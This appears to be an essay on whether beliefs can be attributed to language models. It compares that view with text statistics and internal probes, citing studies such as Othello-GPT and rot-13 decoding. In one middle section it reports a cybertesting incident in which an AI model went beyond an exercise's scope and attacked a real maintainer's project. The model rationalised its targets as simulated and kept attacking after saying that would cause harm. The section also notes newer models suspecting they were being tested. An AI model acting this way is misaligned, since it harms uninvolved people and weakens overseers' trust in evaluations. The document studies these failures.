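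These failures count against trusting a model's reports of its beliefs, but not against attributing beliefs to it. If a model's decisions reflect more information about a patient than its stated probability does, an interpretationist will take those decisions into account when attributing a belief. People's stated probabilities are often incoherent too, and we still attribute beliefs to them.

Models seem to be worse at predicting themselves. In a study of consumer demand, *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) compares a model's choices with the probabilities it stated for making them. The stated probabilities didn't match the choices and produced a markedly different demand curve. The paper suggests that models may be unable to put these probabilities into words, just as people can't say exactly how strong their preferences are.

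*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) reports a similar result for the reasons models give. Its experiments inferred from a model's choices which feature of the options had influenced it most, then compared this with the feature the model named. The choices were regular enough to predict new ones, but the models' own reports only partly matched the pattern in their choices. Exact agreement across different wordings and repeated runs was uncommon, though disagreement was less frequent when one feature clearly outweighed the others. A forecaster would do better to study a model's past choices than to ask it what drives them.

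### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, come closest to the fair test described above. They infer a belief from some of a model's answers and use it to predict the rest. They treat the belief as a hidden number between 0 and 1 that each answer reflects imperfectly.

The experiments used three kinds of case, each with a question that had two possible answers: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player is the werewolf in a party game where one player has a secret role, and which of two versions of a social science experiment will produce the higher result. There were 500 cases of each kind, and a model received 16 requests about each case. In three of them, it had to say how likely the answer was, as a number or on a scale. In the other 13, it had to make a decision, such as whether to test the patient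 or vote against the player.

Twelve of the decisions came with explicit conditions, worded in three ways. The first gave a probability above which the model should act. The second specified how much worse a missed case was than a false alarm. The third offered a bet that wins *r* points if the answer is yes and loses one point if it is no. Someone whose degree of belief in a yes is *z* expects to gain from the bet if *z* × *r* > 1 − *z*, or equivalently if *z* > 1/(*r* + 1). With *r* = 4, the threshold is 20%. Smolin and Wilder chose the numbers so that all three wordings had the same thresholds, from 5% to 33%.

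A simple formula links the hidden number to the decisions:

log-odds of acting = α + β × (log-odds of *z* − log-odds of the threshold)

The log-odds of a probability *p* is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). β measures how sharply the model's behaviour changes around the threshold, and α represents a general bias towards acting or not acting. For example, if α is 0 and β is 3, a model whose degree of belief is one in three will take an action with a 20% threshold about 89% of the time. A larger β would bring this closer to 100%.

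With a flexible enough formula, a single number could encode any set of answers. Smolin and Wilder therefore allowed only relationships that make sense for a belief, in which a higher number always makes the corresponding action more likely. Allowing a second hidden number or more complicated curves didn't noticeably improve the predictions.

The experiment covered nine models. For the most capable, such as GPT-5.6 Terra, beliefs inferred from the three probability questions predicted the model's decisions well, and beliefs inferred from its decisions predicted its probability answers. When two cases received different answers, the inferred belief ranked them correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Less capable models scored much lower.

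The predictions also carried over to new situations. Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula to two of the three wordings and predicted decisions in the third, and did the same with the three kinds of case. The predictions remained highly accurate for the best models, but weaker models needed a separate adjustment for each situation. Weaker models often acted only at a higher probability when the wording presented the decision as a bet, an effect largely absent in the strongest models. People who dislike risk do the same, so the effect doesn't necessarily show that a model has no beliefs.

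Asking models directly for a probability worked better in Smolin and Wilder's study than the results of Yamin and colleagues might suggest. For the best models, one stated probability gave more than 90% of the predictive power that Smolin and Wilder got from all the other answers together. The two findings are compatible because a stated probability can leave out a little of what a model has picked up about a patient and still predict most of its decisions.

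A rival description might explain some of this success. If a model responds to how alarming a patient's record sounds, its answers will agree with one another whether or not it has a belief about kidney disease. Smolin and Wilder mainly compare their formula with chance and with more flexible versions of itself, so a rule that predicted the model's answers directly from the patient's age and test results might do as well in that setting. But such a rule would be useless for the werewolf game, while the belief formula works in both. And if this response to alarming records leads the model to act at a 5% threshold but not at 33%, however the request is worded, it functions as a degree of belief.

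The experiment is limited to short answers about a single yes-or-no question. In these settings, attributing one degree of belief per case to the best current models predicts many different responses. This result answers Goldstein and Levinstein's doubt about whether behaviour supports treating belief as more than a metaphor, and it does so better than anecdotes about chatbots can.

### How much two conversations share

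If each conversation with a model is a separate agent, as Goldstein holds, a forecaster needs to know how much those agents have in common. Smolin and Wilder measured this for two of the models they tested, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. They had each model reason about a case five separate times without asking it for a probability. They then continued from each piece of reasoning five times, asking for a probability each time. With 30 cases, this gave 750 answers per model for each kind of case.

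About half of the variation between answers to the same case came from which piece of reasoning the model started from. A model that happened to notice suspicious behaviour by a werewolf player would presumably keep giving higher probabilities than one that had noticed something reassuring, and in this sense a belief could be attributed to the individual conversation.

Answers given after one piece of reasoning still usually helped to predict decisions made after another, though answers given after the same reasoning generally predicted them better. A forecaster can therefore start with the beliefs a model tends to have and adjust for what has happened in the conversation. Predictions about people need similar adjustments, since two friends who know the same facts may reach different conclusions after thinking about a problem for an hour.

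### What people infer from a model's answers

In these experiments, a fitted formula or another model made or checked the predictions. Ordinary users have to predict a model's behavior in their heads, often after seeing only a few answers. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied how people do this. The study collected 19,000 examples of people who had seen a model get something right or wrong and then judged where else it would succeed. The examples covered 79 tasks from two standard collections of test questions.

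People's judgements were consistent enough for a language-processing program to predict them, but they did not always predict how the models performed. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than less capable ones on the questions people chose to give them. A person who sees a model solve a hard problem may reasonably expect it to solve an easier one, as a human expert would, and so may trust it with questions it gets wrong.

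The study is about whether a model will answer correctly, not about particular beliefs, and GPT-4 is several generations old. It still matters for Dennett's argument, which relied on how well people predict one another, because Vafa and colleagues found that people's habits of prediction can be systematic and still mislead them about a language model. People may have to learn to see the real pattern, as chess players learn to read a position.

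### When a model's answers and actions come apart

A long task tests a belief attribution more severely than a single question does, because the model has many chances to act on the attributed belief. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, it tried to attack a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise. In its reasoning, the model described the people involved as simulated.

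A simple explanation for this is that Mythos 5 believed no real person was involved and would have stopped if it had known otherwise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this explanation by replaying the situation in a simulation without internet access. During long tasks, software replaces a model's earlier work with a summary. The researchers edited this summary to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise, then let Mythos 5 continue the task. Separately, they gave it the same summary and asked about the maintainer and what the exercise allowed.

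As one would expect, after about four additions Mythos 5 was more likely than not to say that an attack would be out of bounds and would harm a real person. But its actions did not change, and with 16 additions it still went ahead with the attack in every run. Knowing what it said about harm would not have helped a forecaster predict whether it would attack.

Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. The result depended partly on the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between what the models said and what they did in just three models, all from Anthropic.

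The models' answers may have little to do with the beliefs that guide their actions. On Goldstein's view, the run that answered the question and the run that continued the task might even be different agents. But the two runs shared nearly everything until the researchers asked the question, so the difference must come from what the model was doing at the time.

Mythos 5 may instead have had the belief but not used it, as people do when they drive towards their old office on the first day of a new job. The reasoning traces are some evidence for this. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm. Asking the question may have led the model to use a belief it hadn't used during the task. If so, having the model answer the question and then continue the same run should reduce the attacks.

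Järviniemi and colleagues favour motivated reasoning as the explanation, in which a model reaches whichever conclusion lets it continue. For instance, Mythos 5 noticed that the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant and inferred that the maintainer was an AI, although plenty of human programmers use such assistants. The researchers listed 15 kinds of bad argument like this, and all those they found in the models' answers supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable models from the same company, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. It also became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as the task went on, without new evidence.

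The forecaster may instead be wrong about what the model wants. Believing that an action would harm someone should lead a model to stop only if it wants to avoid harm more than it wants to finish. When Järviniemi and colleagues added a section to the summary that told Mythos 5 not to attack, it stopped in 22 of 25 runs, whereas 16 pieces of information about the maintainer had not stopped it. These results fit a model that mainly wants to complete its task and gives little weight to harm unless something in its context rules the action out.

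A model might also have suspected, correctly, that the replay was a simulation, and so attacked without expecting to hurt anyone, while still giving the cautious answer when asked. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of the replay because it recognised the simulation so often. Suspecting a simulation can't fully explain Mythos 5's behaviour, because the original target was real. In a larger set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 also wrote that the online services it was using were real more often than it wrote that they were simulated.

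Of these readings, motivated reasoning and a strong desire to finish the task explain the most, and they complement each other. Both still attribute beliefs to the model but drop the assumption that it reasons impartially and cares about what it says it cares about. The evidence comes largely from the models' reasoning and answers, which may not show what produced the behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues also had no details of how the models were trained, so they call their account of the causes a hypothesis.

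In the larger set of scenarios, Mythos 5 took its attack to the final stage in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for its successor, Mythos 5.1. When Mythos 5 didn't get that far, its reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, whereas newer Anthropic models' reasoning was mostly about the attack being harmful or out of bounds. The newer models may be better behaved, but they were also much more likely to suspect that they were being tested, a possibility Mythos 5 mentioned in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell which of the two explains the improvement. The second explanation attributes a belief to the models, and only it predicts that the attacks should return when a model has no reason to suspect a test.

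## Experiments on how far text statistics predict what models do

Smolin and Wilder found that belief attribution predicts the decisions of capable models fairly well. But it fails to predict most of the models' wording and many of their mistakes. Text statistics might predict both better.

### Predicting the next word by counting

An n-gram is a sequence of *n* words. An n-gram model predicts the next word from the *n* − 1 words before it, by counting what followed those words in a body of text:

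P(next word | last *n* − 1 words) = count(last *n* − 1 words, then next word) / count(last *n* − 1 words)

Suppose "city in" occurs 1,000 times in a text, followed by "the" 400 times and by "England" 10 times. A 3-gram model then gives "the" a probability of 40% and "England" 1%. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) uses the phrase "London is the biggest city in" to show the weakness of this method. A 3-gram model uses only the last two words, "city in", so it would make the same prediction if the sentence began with "Tokyo". Using more words would help, but most long phrases don't occur in the text, so there are no counts for them. In practice *n* can't be much larger than 4 or 5.

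*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes an infini-gram model, which has no fixed *n*. It finds the longest run of the most recent words that occurs anywhere in the training text and counts which words came next. If the training text contains "is the biggest city in" but never with "London" in front, the model uses the shorter phrase, so "London" doesn't affect the prediction.

### The best rule for each token

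Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, used more flexible counting rules. Each rule uses up to seven recent tokens and can keep a token, drop it or allow any token in its place. After "the tired dog", for example, one rule counts what followed exactly those words in the training text. Another drops "tired" and counts what followed "the dog". A third counts what followed "the", then any word, then "dog". Combining these options gave him several hundred rules.

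He trained a small model (160 million weights) on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories that GPT-4 wrote, and a larger one (1.4 billion weights) on Wikipedia. For each token in new stories and articles, he found the rule whose probabilities were closest to the model's, then checked whether the rule and the model gave the highest probability to the same next token.

| | TinyStories | Wikipedia |
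|---|---|---|
| Best rule for each token agrees with the model | 79% | 68% |
| One rule for all tokens agrees with the model | 57% | 44% |
| Model's favourite is the actual next token | 70% | 55% |

In one story, Roxy "loved to climb". The model predicted "play" after "loved to", and so did the best rule, which counted which words followed a full stop, any one word and then "loved to". The rule therefore matched the model's prediction even though that prediction was wrong.

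The high figures in the first row depend on hindsight, because Nguyen chose each rule after seeing the model's probabilities. He calls the result a description and not an explanation, since he can't tell in advance which rule will fit. Enough rules would guarantee a match. For example, a set with one rule for each token in the vocabulary, each always predicting its own token, would agree with the model every time. So Nguyen also checks how close the rules come to the model's full set of probabilities. His rules do capture something about the model, since the average distance fell from 0.74 for rules that used one token to 0.27 for rules that used up to seven, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap.

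The two-part score would still count the bits a forecaster needs to name a rule at every token. Naming a rule takes eight or nine bits if all the rules are equally common, while picking a token directly from Nguyen's vocabulary of about 32,700 takes 15. So naming the rule takes more than half as many bits as naming the token, and the rule's prediction is still wrong for a fifth of the tokens. The second row of the table is a fairer measure of what counting can predict, because it comes from a single rule. That rule uses the longest run of the most recent tokens, up to seven, that appears in the training text.

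Nguyen also trained five models on the same stories in different orders. One of the simpler rules usually fitted well when all five gave similar probabilities, even if the preceding words were rare in the training text, but no single rule could fit all five when they disagreed.

He doesn't think that rules of this kind describe the most advanced models. Writing a rhyming thirty-line poem about mathematics, he says, requires a conceptual understanding of language that goes beyond matching tokens. He speculates that such models might apply rules to categories of words, but leaves open whether anyone could write down a short set of these rules.

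### Three statistics chosen in advance

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) give a statistical description without hindsight in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*. They predicted the log probability a model gives a word from a weighted sum of three quantities: how common the word is, its 5-gram probability, and how close it is in meaning to the words before it. The third covers cases like putting "airplane" in front of a sentence about jobs, which makes "pilot" more likely.

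They tested 1,418 snapshots of models at different stages of pretraining, with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters. The test sentences came from the web and did not appear in the models' training text. Early in training, the three quantities explained 86% to 98% of the variation in the models' log-probabilities. This share then fell, but after the first few steps of training it was never below half. It was almost as high for words that the researchers hadn't used to set the weights of the sum.

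This is a real pattern by Dennett's test, and a very compact one apart from the word counts themselves. But much of its success comes from models giving common words higher probabilities than rare ones, which is little help in predicting which of two plausible answers a model will give. One example is Frankish's question about where Balzac married. "Paris" is a far more common word than "Berdychiv", and presumably closer in meaning to other words about a French novelist, so the three statistics would favour Paris unless the exact phrase was in the training text. They might explain why ChatGPT sometimes answered Paris, but they would not predict well what a model that reliably says Berdychiv will answer.

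The fit also fell furthest in the largest models, during the stage of training when they began to outperform smaller ones on standard tests. Michaelov and colleagues infer that those models were responding to more complex cues. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) reports a similar trend in the same family of models. The correlation between the models' predictions and 5-gram scores from Wikipedia was 0.57 for a model with 70 million weights and 0.44 for one with 2.8 billion. Today's leading models are far larger and have also been through post-training, so these three statistics probably explain less of what they write.

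More elaborate statistics could close part of the gap. *What's in a Tree?* (2026) compares several ways of estimating n-gram probabilities from limited data, including a new one that arranges the words in a tree. An infini-gram model combined with a small neural network stopped improving at about eight words of context. According to the paper, well-trained deep sequence models, which include language models, give better estimates than these methods for long contexts. This makes it harder to replace beliefs with text statistics. If the best way to find out what usually follows a long passage is to train a language model and run it, the statistics are not a separate and simpler description of what the model will do.

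### Ciphers with likely and unlikely answers

Text statistics can also predict when a model will fail. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned that a system trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is likely text, even in tasks where likelihood ought to be irrelevant. One of their tasks was decoding rot-13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet. The decoding method is the same whatever the message says.

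The experiment used three kinds of message. The likely ones were sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" Another model made less likely ones by swapping in unexpected words, as in "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" The least likely ones had those words shuffled, as in "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" GPT-4 decoded 51% of the likely messages correctly but only 13% of the least likely ones. When it had to reverse the order of a list of words, it succeeded 97% of the time if the answer was a likely sentence and 53% if it wasn't.

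Their explanation uses Bayes' rule. The most probable output, given an input, is the one that maximises

P(input | output) × P(output)

Only one message fits a given rot-13 text exactly, so in principle the first factor alone determines the answer. But a model that decodes imprecisely will give some weight to wrong messages too. If it rates the encoded text as six times more probable given the right message than given a wrong one, but people are 20 times more likely to write the wrong message, the model will favor the wrong message.

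Models also did better on common tasks than on equally complex rare ones. GPT-4 could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but got the answer wrong when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31. When it decoded a cipher that shifts letters by 12 places instead of the more common 13, it wrote "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" instead of "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning".

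In Dennett's betting story, Brown finds order in the dots that Jones treats as noise, and these results put McCoy and colleagues in Brown's position. A forecaster who says "GPT-4 knows how rot-13 works and wants to decode the message" expects correct answers and has to treat the failures as noise, but the likelihood of the message helps to predict them. Suppose half the messages are likely and half are of the least likely kind, so that GPT-4 gets 32% right overall. Recording whether each answer is right takes about 0.90 bits per answer if you know only the overall rate, and 0.78 if you also know which kind each message is. This modest saving concerns only whether GPT-4 will be right. When it is wrong, the likelihood of the message gives some reason to expect a fluent sentence, but doesn't help predict its subject, such as the apocalypse.

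The pattern also counts less against belief attribution than it may seem to. Someone reading bad handwriting also relies on what people usually write, and will sometimes misread an odd sentence as an ordinary one. The Bayesian explanation describes GPT-4 as behaving like a sensible reader with blurred vision, though McCoy and colleagues don't claim that it actually performs the Bayesian calculation. GPT-4 differs from a person in making such errors on a task that anyone can do with a pencil and some patience.

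### The same effect in newer models

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues later repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model post-trained to reason before answering. Its accuracy on rot-13 ranged from 92% for the most likely messages to 47% for the least likely. It did much better than GPT-4, but the gap between likely and unlikely messages was no smaller. It also tended to generate more reasoning tokens before unlikely answers.

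By contrast, the gap between common and rare tasks had nearly vanished. The model formed acronyms from the second letters of words almost as accurately as from the first letters (99.9% against 100%), though it used far more reasoning tokens. The gap returned only when the researchers made the tasks harder, for instance by asking the model to put words that all began with *i* in reverse alphabetical order.

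McCoy and colleagues suggested that letting models run code might remove the remaining sensitivity. Many current models now run code routinely. A short program that shifts letters works equally well on every message, so if a model writes one, the likelihood of the message should be almost no help in predicting the result. A forecaster could predict the result better by asking whether the model knows that a program is the reliable method.

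*Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) measures the effect in another way. It gives Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3.2 strings of random letters and asks which shift cipher produced them. Because the strings contain no message, all 26 shifts are equally plausible, and any steady preference must come from the model. If a model kept choosing 13, a statistician would explain that rot-13 is by far the most common shift cipher in text from the internet. Someone who attributes beliefs to models would say that the model correctly thinks most shift ciphers are rot-13. Both would make the same prediction about the random strings. Their predictions would differ only for other behaviour, such as which shift the model tries first when it writes a program to break a cipher.

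A model's confidence can also depend on details irrelevant to the answer. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) tests a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on physics problems, each written in several versions with the same solution. In 35 groups of problems, the versions differed in an irrelevant variable. In 12 of those groups, at least one version reduced the probability of the right answer by 39% or more. A forecaster who assumed only that the model believes the answer is 4 would predict no change. The forecaster can still use that belief for most groups, but has to add that irrelevant details easily affect small models' confidence.

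### Tracing answers to the training text

How often a subject appears in the training text helps predict how well a model will handle it. Nguyen cites several studies that found this, including work by Razeghi and colleagues on arithmetic and by Kandpal and colleagues on obscure facts. This helps forecast which questions a model will get wrong, but it is hardly an alternative to belief attribution, because people also know more about things they have often read about. Frequencies explain which beliefs a model is likely to have acquired, as they did in the invented quiz about 100 facts.

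The form of the sentences in the training text also affects what models can answer. Nguyen mentions the "reversal curse", Berglund and colleagues' discovery that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" fail to learn that B is A. A model might learn from its training text that Balzac's wife was Ewelina Hańska and be unable to name Hańska's husband. If we attributed to the model the belief that the two were married, we would expect it to answer both questions. We would predict its answers better if we knew the order in which the training sentences named the couple. People have milder versions of the problem, such as trouble reciting the alphabet backwards, but few would remember who Balzac's wife was and forget whose husband he was.

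Researchers who have a model's training text can also look for the sources of a single answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a tool called OLMoTrace, which searches the training text for the longest passages that match the model's answer word for word. If ChatGPT's sentence about Berdychiv were copied from a biography, memorisation would be the obvious explanation for it, but would not explain the later advice to Sally about where to travel. A match alone is also weak evidence that the answer came from a particular document, because phrases like "was born in the city of" occur in many unrelated documents. To show that the answer depended on a document, researchers would have to retrain the model without it and see whether the answer changed.

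### One fact in other wordings, languages and tasks

Nguyen, and Michaelov and colleagues, predict the next word in ordinary running text. Belief attribution is instead meant to predict, from one answer, what a system will say and do when the words are different.

Suppose a chatbot says in English that Balzac married in Paris. Someone who attributes that belief to it expects the same answer in French. Counts of English phrases don't predict the French answer, since hardly any of those phrases occur in French. A statistician could count French phrases instead, but those are different data and may favour Berdychiv. Researchers could pick facts on which English and French texts tend to disagree, and check whether a model's French answers match its own English answers or the French texts. If they match the texts, someone predicting its answers needs a separate list of beliefs for each language,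 and belief attribution loses much of its advantage in compression.

Some recent evidence shows models responding to a text's content more than to its wording. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) introduces models trained to assign probabilities to their answers, and tests whether those probabilities depend on the evidence. Removing a sentence or paragraph that supported an answer lowered the answer's probability in 90% to 97% of cases, by an average of 29 to 61 percentage points depending on model size. Adding an irrelevant sentence or removing an irrelevant paragraph changed it by less than 1.5 points on average. The larger models also gave more consistent probabilities across related questions.

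This is how a believer should respond to evidence, but a model that only measured word association could react in a similar way, because supporting paragraphs may share more words with the right answer than irrelevant ones do. Swapping the names in a supporting paragraph would separate the two explanations, because the paragraph would contain the same words but support another answer. The StartLux models were also trained for this kind of task, so the result may not hold for chatbots in general.

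Smolin and Wilder's results are harder to explain with text statistics alone. N-gram counts might predict the wording of each answer, but there is no obvious way to use them to predict that a model that says "fairly likely" in one conversation will accept a bet in another. A statistician could fit a formula connecting the two, but a formula that predicts many different decisions from one number per case is what Smolin and Wilder mean by a belief.

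The results are consistent if the two methods have different strengths. Word statistics are better for predicting a model's phrasing and also identify many of the cases where it will make mistakes, while belief attribution is better for using behavior on one task to predict behavior on another. Simple statistics add less as models become more capable, although the results for o1-preview show that they can remain informative after other weaknesses have disappeared.

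### Proofs that nobody had written

A frequency account should have the most trouble explaining correct text that differs from anything people have written, such as recent AI-generated mathematical proofs. In October 2026 OpenAI released AI-generated solutions to hundreds of open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to the model and published 372 results, 42% of them with a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

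One result was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, it is extremely hard to find approximate solutions even slightly better than those a standard method gives. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" (a way of encoding messages with built-in redundancy) and called the construction "alien craziness".

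Multiplying two *n* by *n* matrices (tables of numbers) takes a number of steps that grows roughly as *n* to some power, and mathematicians had spent decades trying to find the smallest possible power. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains that they had got it down to about 2.37, and that many of them expected the true value to be 2. Surprisingly, the AI proved that it is exactly 9/4. Three groups of human researchers have since reproduced or extended one half of the result, that 9/4 is achievable.

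A count of how people finished sentences about this exponent would have predicted 2. This rules out the simplest frequency account, in which a model repeats whatever people have most often written. Critics have called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that the models string words together by probability without regard to meaning. Aaronson (2026) used the phrase as a joke in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, after Anthropic's models proved the hypothesis in November, but many readers took it literally.

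But belief attribution would not have predicted 9/4 either. Dennett's rule is to attribute the beliefs that a system has had good grounds to form, and before October the model had much better grounds for thinking the exponent was 2. At most, a forecaster could have said that a very good mathematician would find the right answer, whatever it was. So a surprising proof isn't in itself evidence that the model has beliefs. Attributing a belief becomes useful once the proof exists. If we give the model its proof and ask it to review a paper that assumes the exponent is 2, we can expect it to object. In a new conversation without the proof, the same model would presumably still say that most experts expect 2. This illustrates Goldstein's view that separate conversations are separate agents.

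A defender of text statistics can reply that new text can consist of familiar steps, which is a better reply than the parrot account. If a proof has 1,000 steps, and each had a 90% chance of following the ones before it, the chance of that exact proof was only about 2 in 10⁴⁶. So a system that continues text in likely ways can write something nobody has written. Moshkovitz's complaints about the paper fit this account well. She found irrelevant citations and a lot of "name dropping of previous work", as one would expect from a system that has learned what papers usually look like.

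This explains why the proof is new, but not why it is correct. Nearly all long sequences of plausible steps contain a mistake, and Lean rejects a proof with a single invalid step, however natural that step sounds. Luck is not a good explanation either. Leech and colleagues put the average computing time at about three hours per result, and only 21% of the results were counterexamples, which a system might find by trying many cases. Most of the others had to establish a general claim. There was some selection, since over 90% of the problems produced no published result. OpenAI released its prompts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders can't tell how much guidance the model had for the rest.

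The statistician can add that post-training rewarded the model for correct reasoning, which changed which continuations were likely. That is plausible, but a forecaster using this explanation has to work out which steps are valid and which would help prove the theorem. The rule "it continues the text as an expert would" is no easier to use, because no expert had found this proof, and many would have started from the wrong answer. The forecaster would have to imagine a mathematician better than any who contributed to the training text and work out what that mathematician would conclude.

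## Evidence from inside the models

A model's past answers often leave open what it will do with a new kind of question, but looking inside the network can help. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a network that learned a general method for modular addition, which turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. Researchers switched off different parts of the network at various points in training and found that it had learned this method before it did well on new sums. Its accuracy on new sums rose only as training removed the memorised answers. Someone who had found the method before then could have expected the network to improve, even though its answers alone gave reason to expect continued failure.

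This gives a follower of Dennett a reason to care about internals. Dennett thinks a belief attribution is true because of a pattern in the system's behaviour, which includes what it would do in untested situations. The mechanism is evidence about that untested behaviour. Fodor requires more of the internals, because he thinks a system has a belief only if the pattern also appears inside it.

### Othello-GPT

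The best-known search for such an inner pattern uses the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was only a list of squares, such as E3, D3, C5. The model never received the rules or any sign that there was a board.

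After training, the model's top choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. It hadn't simply memorised games. When Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, its error rate on games it had never seen was still only 0.02%.

They then used probes to classify each square of the board as black, white or empty. A probe is a small separate network that receives the numbers inside a model partway through its computation, but not the model's input. The best probes misclassified about 1.7% of the squares. A flexible probe might supply most of the board itself, just as a long enough key can "find" a chess game in random debris. To check for this, Li and colleagues also tried the same kind of probe on an untrained network, and it misclassified about 26% of the squares. The difference therefore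 came from what Othello-GPT had learned.

A network can contain information that it never uses. To test for this, Li and colleagues adjusted Othello-GPT's internal numbers until the probe's output for one square changed to a different colour, then let the computation continue. If the network uses this inner board to predict moves, it should now predict the moves that are legal on the altered board. Measured against the legal moves on the altered board, the network's predictions contained an average of 2.68 errors before the adjustment and 0.12 after it. The method worked just as well for positions that no legal game can reach.

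This is strong evidence that text statistics alone don't explain the moves. The list of moves was the same before and after the change, so a forecaster using only that list would have predicted no difference.

Beckmann and Queloz retell Li's analogy of a crow that listens to Othello games through a window and begins to call out legal moves. Someone finds two kinds of seeds on its perch, laid out like the discs on the board. If the person rearranges the seeds and the crow then calls out a move that is legal only in the new arrangement, it is hard to deny that the crow has been keeping track of the game.

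### A board computed by many narrow rules

Li and colleagues' simplest probes, which only compute weighted sums, were wrong about more than 20% of the squares. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, discovered why. Othello-GPT encodes discs as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Simple probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were right up to 99.6% of the time. "It takes E6 to be black" is therefore a translation of what the network encodes, which is easy to make if you know whose turn it is.

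Othello-GPT seems to work out the board from a large number of very specific rules. It can't update the board after each move, as a person would, because its eight layers are too few to go through 60 moves one after another. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron, discovered in earlier work, that follows one such rule. If the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 already have discs on them, the neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule doesn't apply anywhere else on the board. The neuron doesn't take into account whose discs are on B4 and C4, so it makes mistakes that other parts of the network have to correct.

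Singh and colleagues searched for more rules automatically. In the network's layer 5, which mainly helps to pick out legal moves, short combinations of conditions described 913 of the 2,048 neurons well. The network still predicted legal moves well when the researchers replaced neurons like these with the rules. They also switched off the neurons that respond to one way of making a square legal. This reduced the square's probability more when it was legal in that way than when it was legal for another reason. But in about seven cases out of ten, the move kept more than a tenth of its original probability, so the network must have other ways of finding it.

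The network may still have a belief about the square, that it is black, even though it uses many rules to get there. The rules explain how the network works out the board, much as the workings of the eye and brain explain how a person comes to see a disc as black. Together, they produce a state that a simple probe can read and that affects the network's moves.

The attribution is also much shorter than the hundreds of narrow rules. Listing the contents of 64 squares takes about 101 bits, and a forecaster who knows how to play Othello can work out the board from the moves without the list. The rules therefore can't make the board dispensable by Suñé and Martínez's definition.

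The attribution has limits. Nanda and colleagues found that, from the middle of the game onwards, the network sometimes identified all the legal moves in an earlier layer than the first one where their probes could read the whole board. In those cases it must have found the moves without the complete board. Changing the represented board still changed its moves late in the game, so it appears to use more than one method. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, also found that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves rises during a game, to about 7% at move 58. A network with a correct board and knowledge of the rules should give them almost none. The difference may arise because the network uses a patchwork of narrow rules.

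Othello-GPT would only partly meet Fodor's requirements for belief. It has an inner state for each square but uses those states only to predict the next move. A person's belief that the disc on E6 is black can also lead them to mention it to a friend, regret it or draw the board.

### Legal turns on an impossible map

Legal moves alone are weak evidence that a model represents the board internally. Vafa, Chen and colleagues illustrate this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) with a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks a column at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

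Vafa and colleagues propose a stricter test. If two sequences of moves lead to the same position, a model that keeps track of positions should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different positions, the model should distinguish the continuations that are possible from one position but not the other. They applied this test to models trained on directions through Manhattan. Each training example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns. Some models learned from the shortest routes, some from routes that were shortest under varying traffic conditions, and some from random walks.

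| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the current intersection | Same continuations from the same place | Continuations that distinguish two places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | almost 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest in varying traffic | almost 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% |
| Random walks | almost 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

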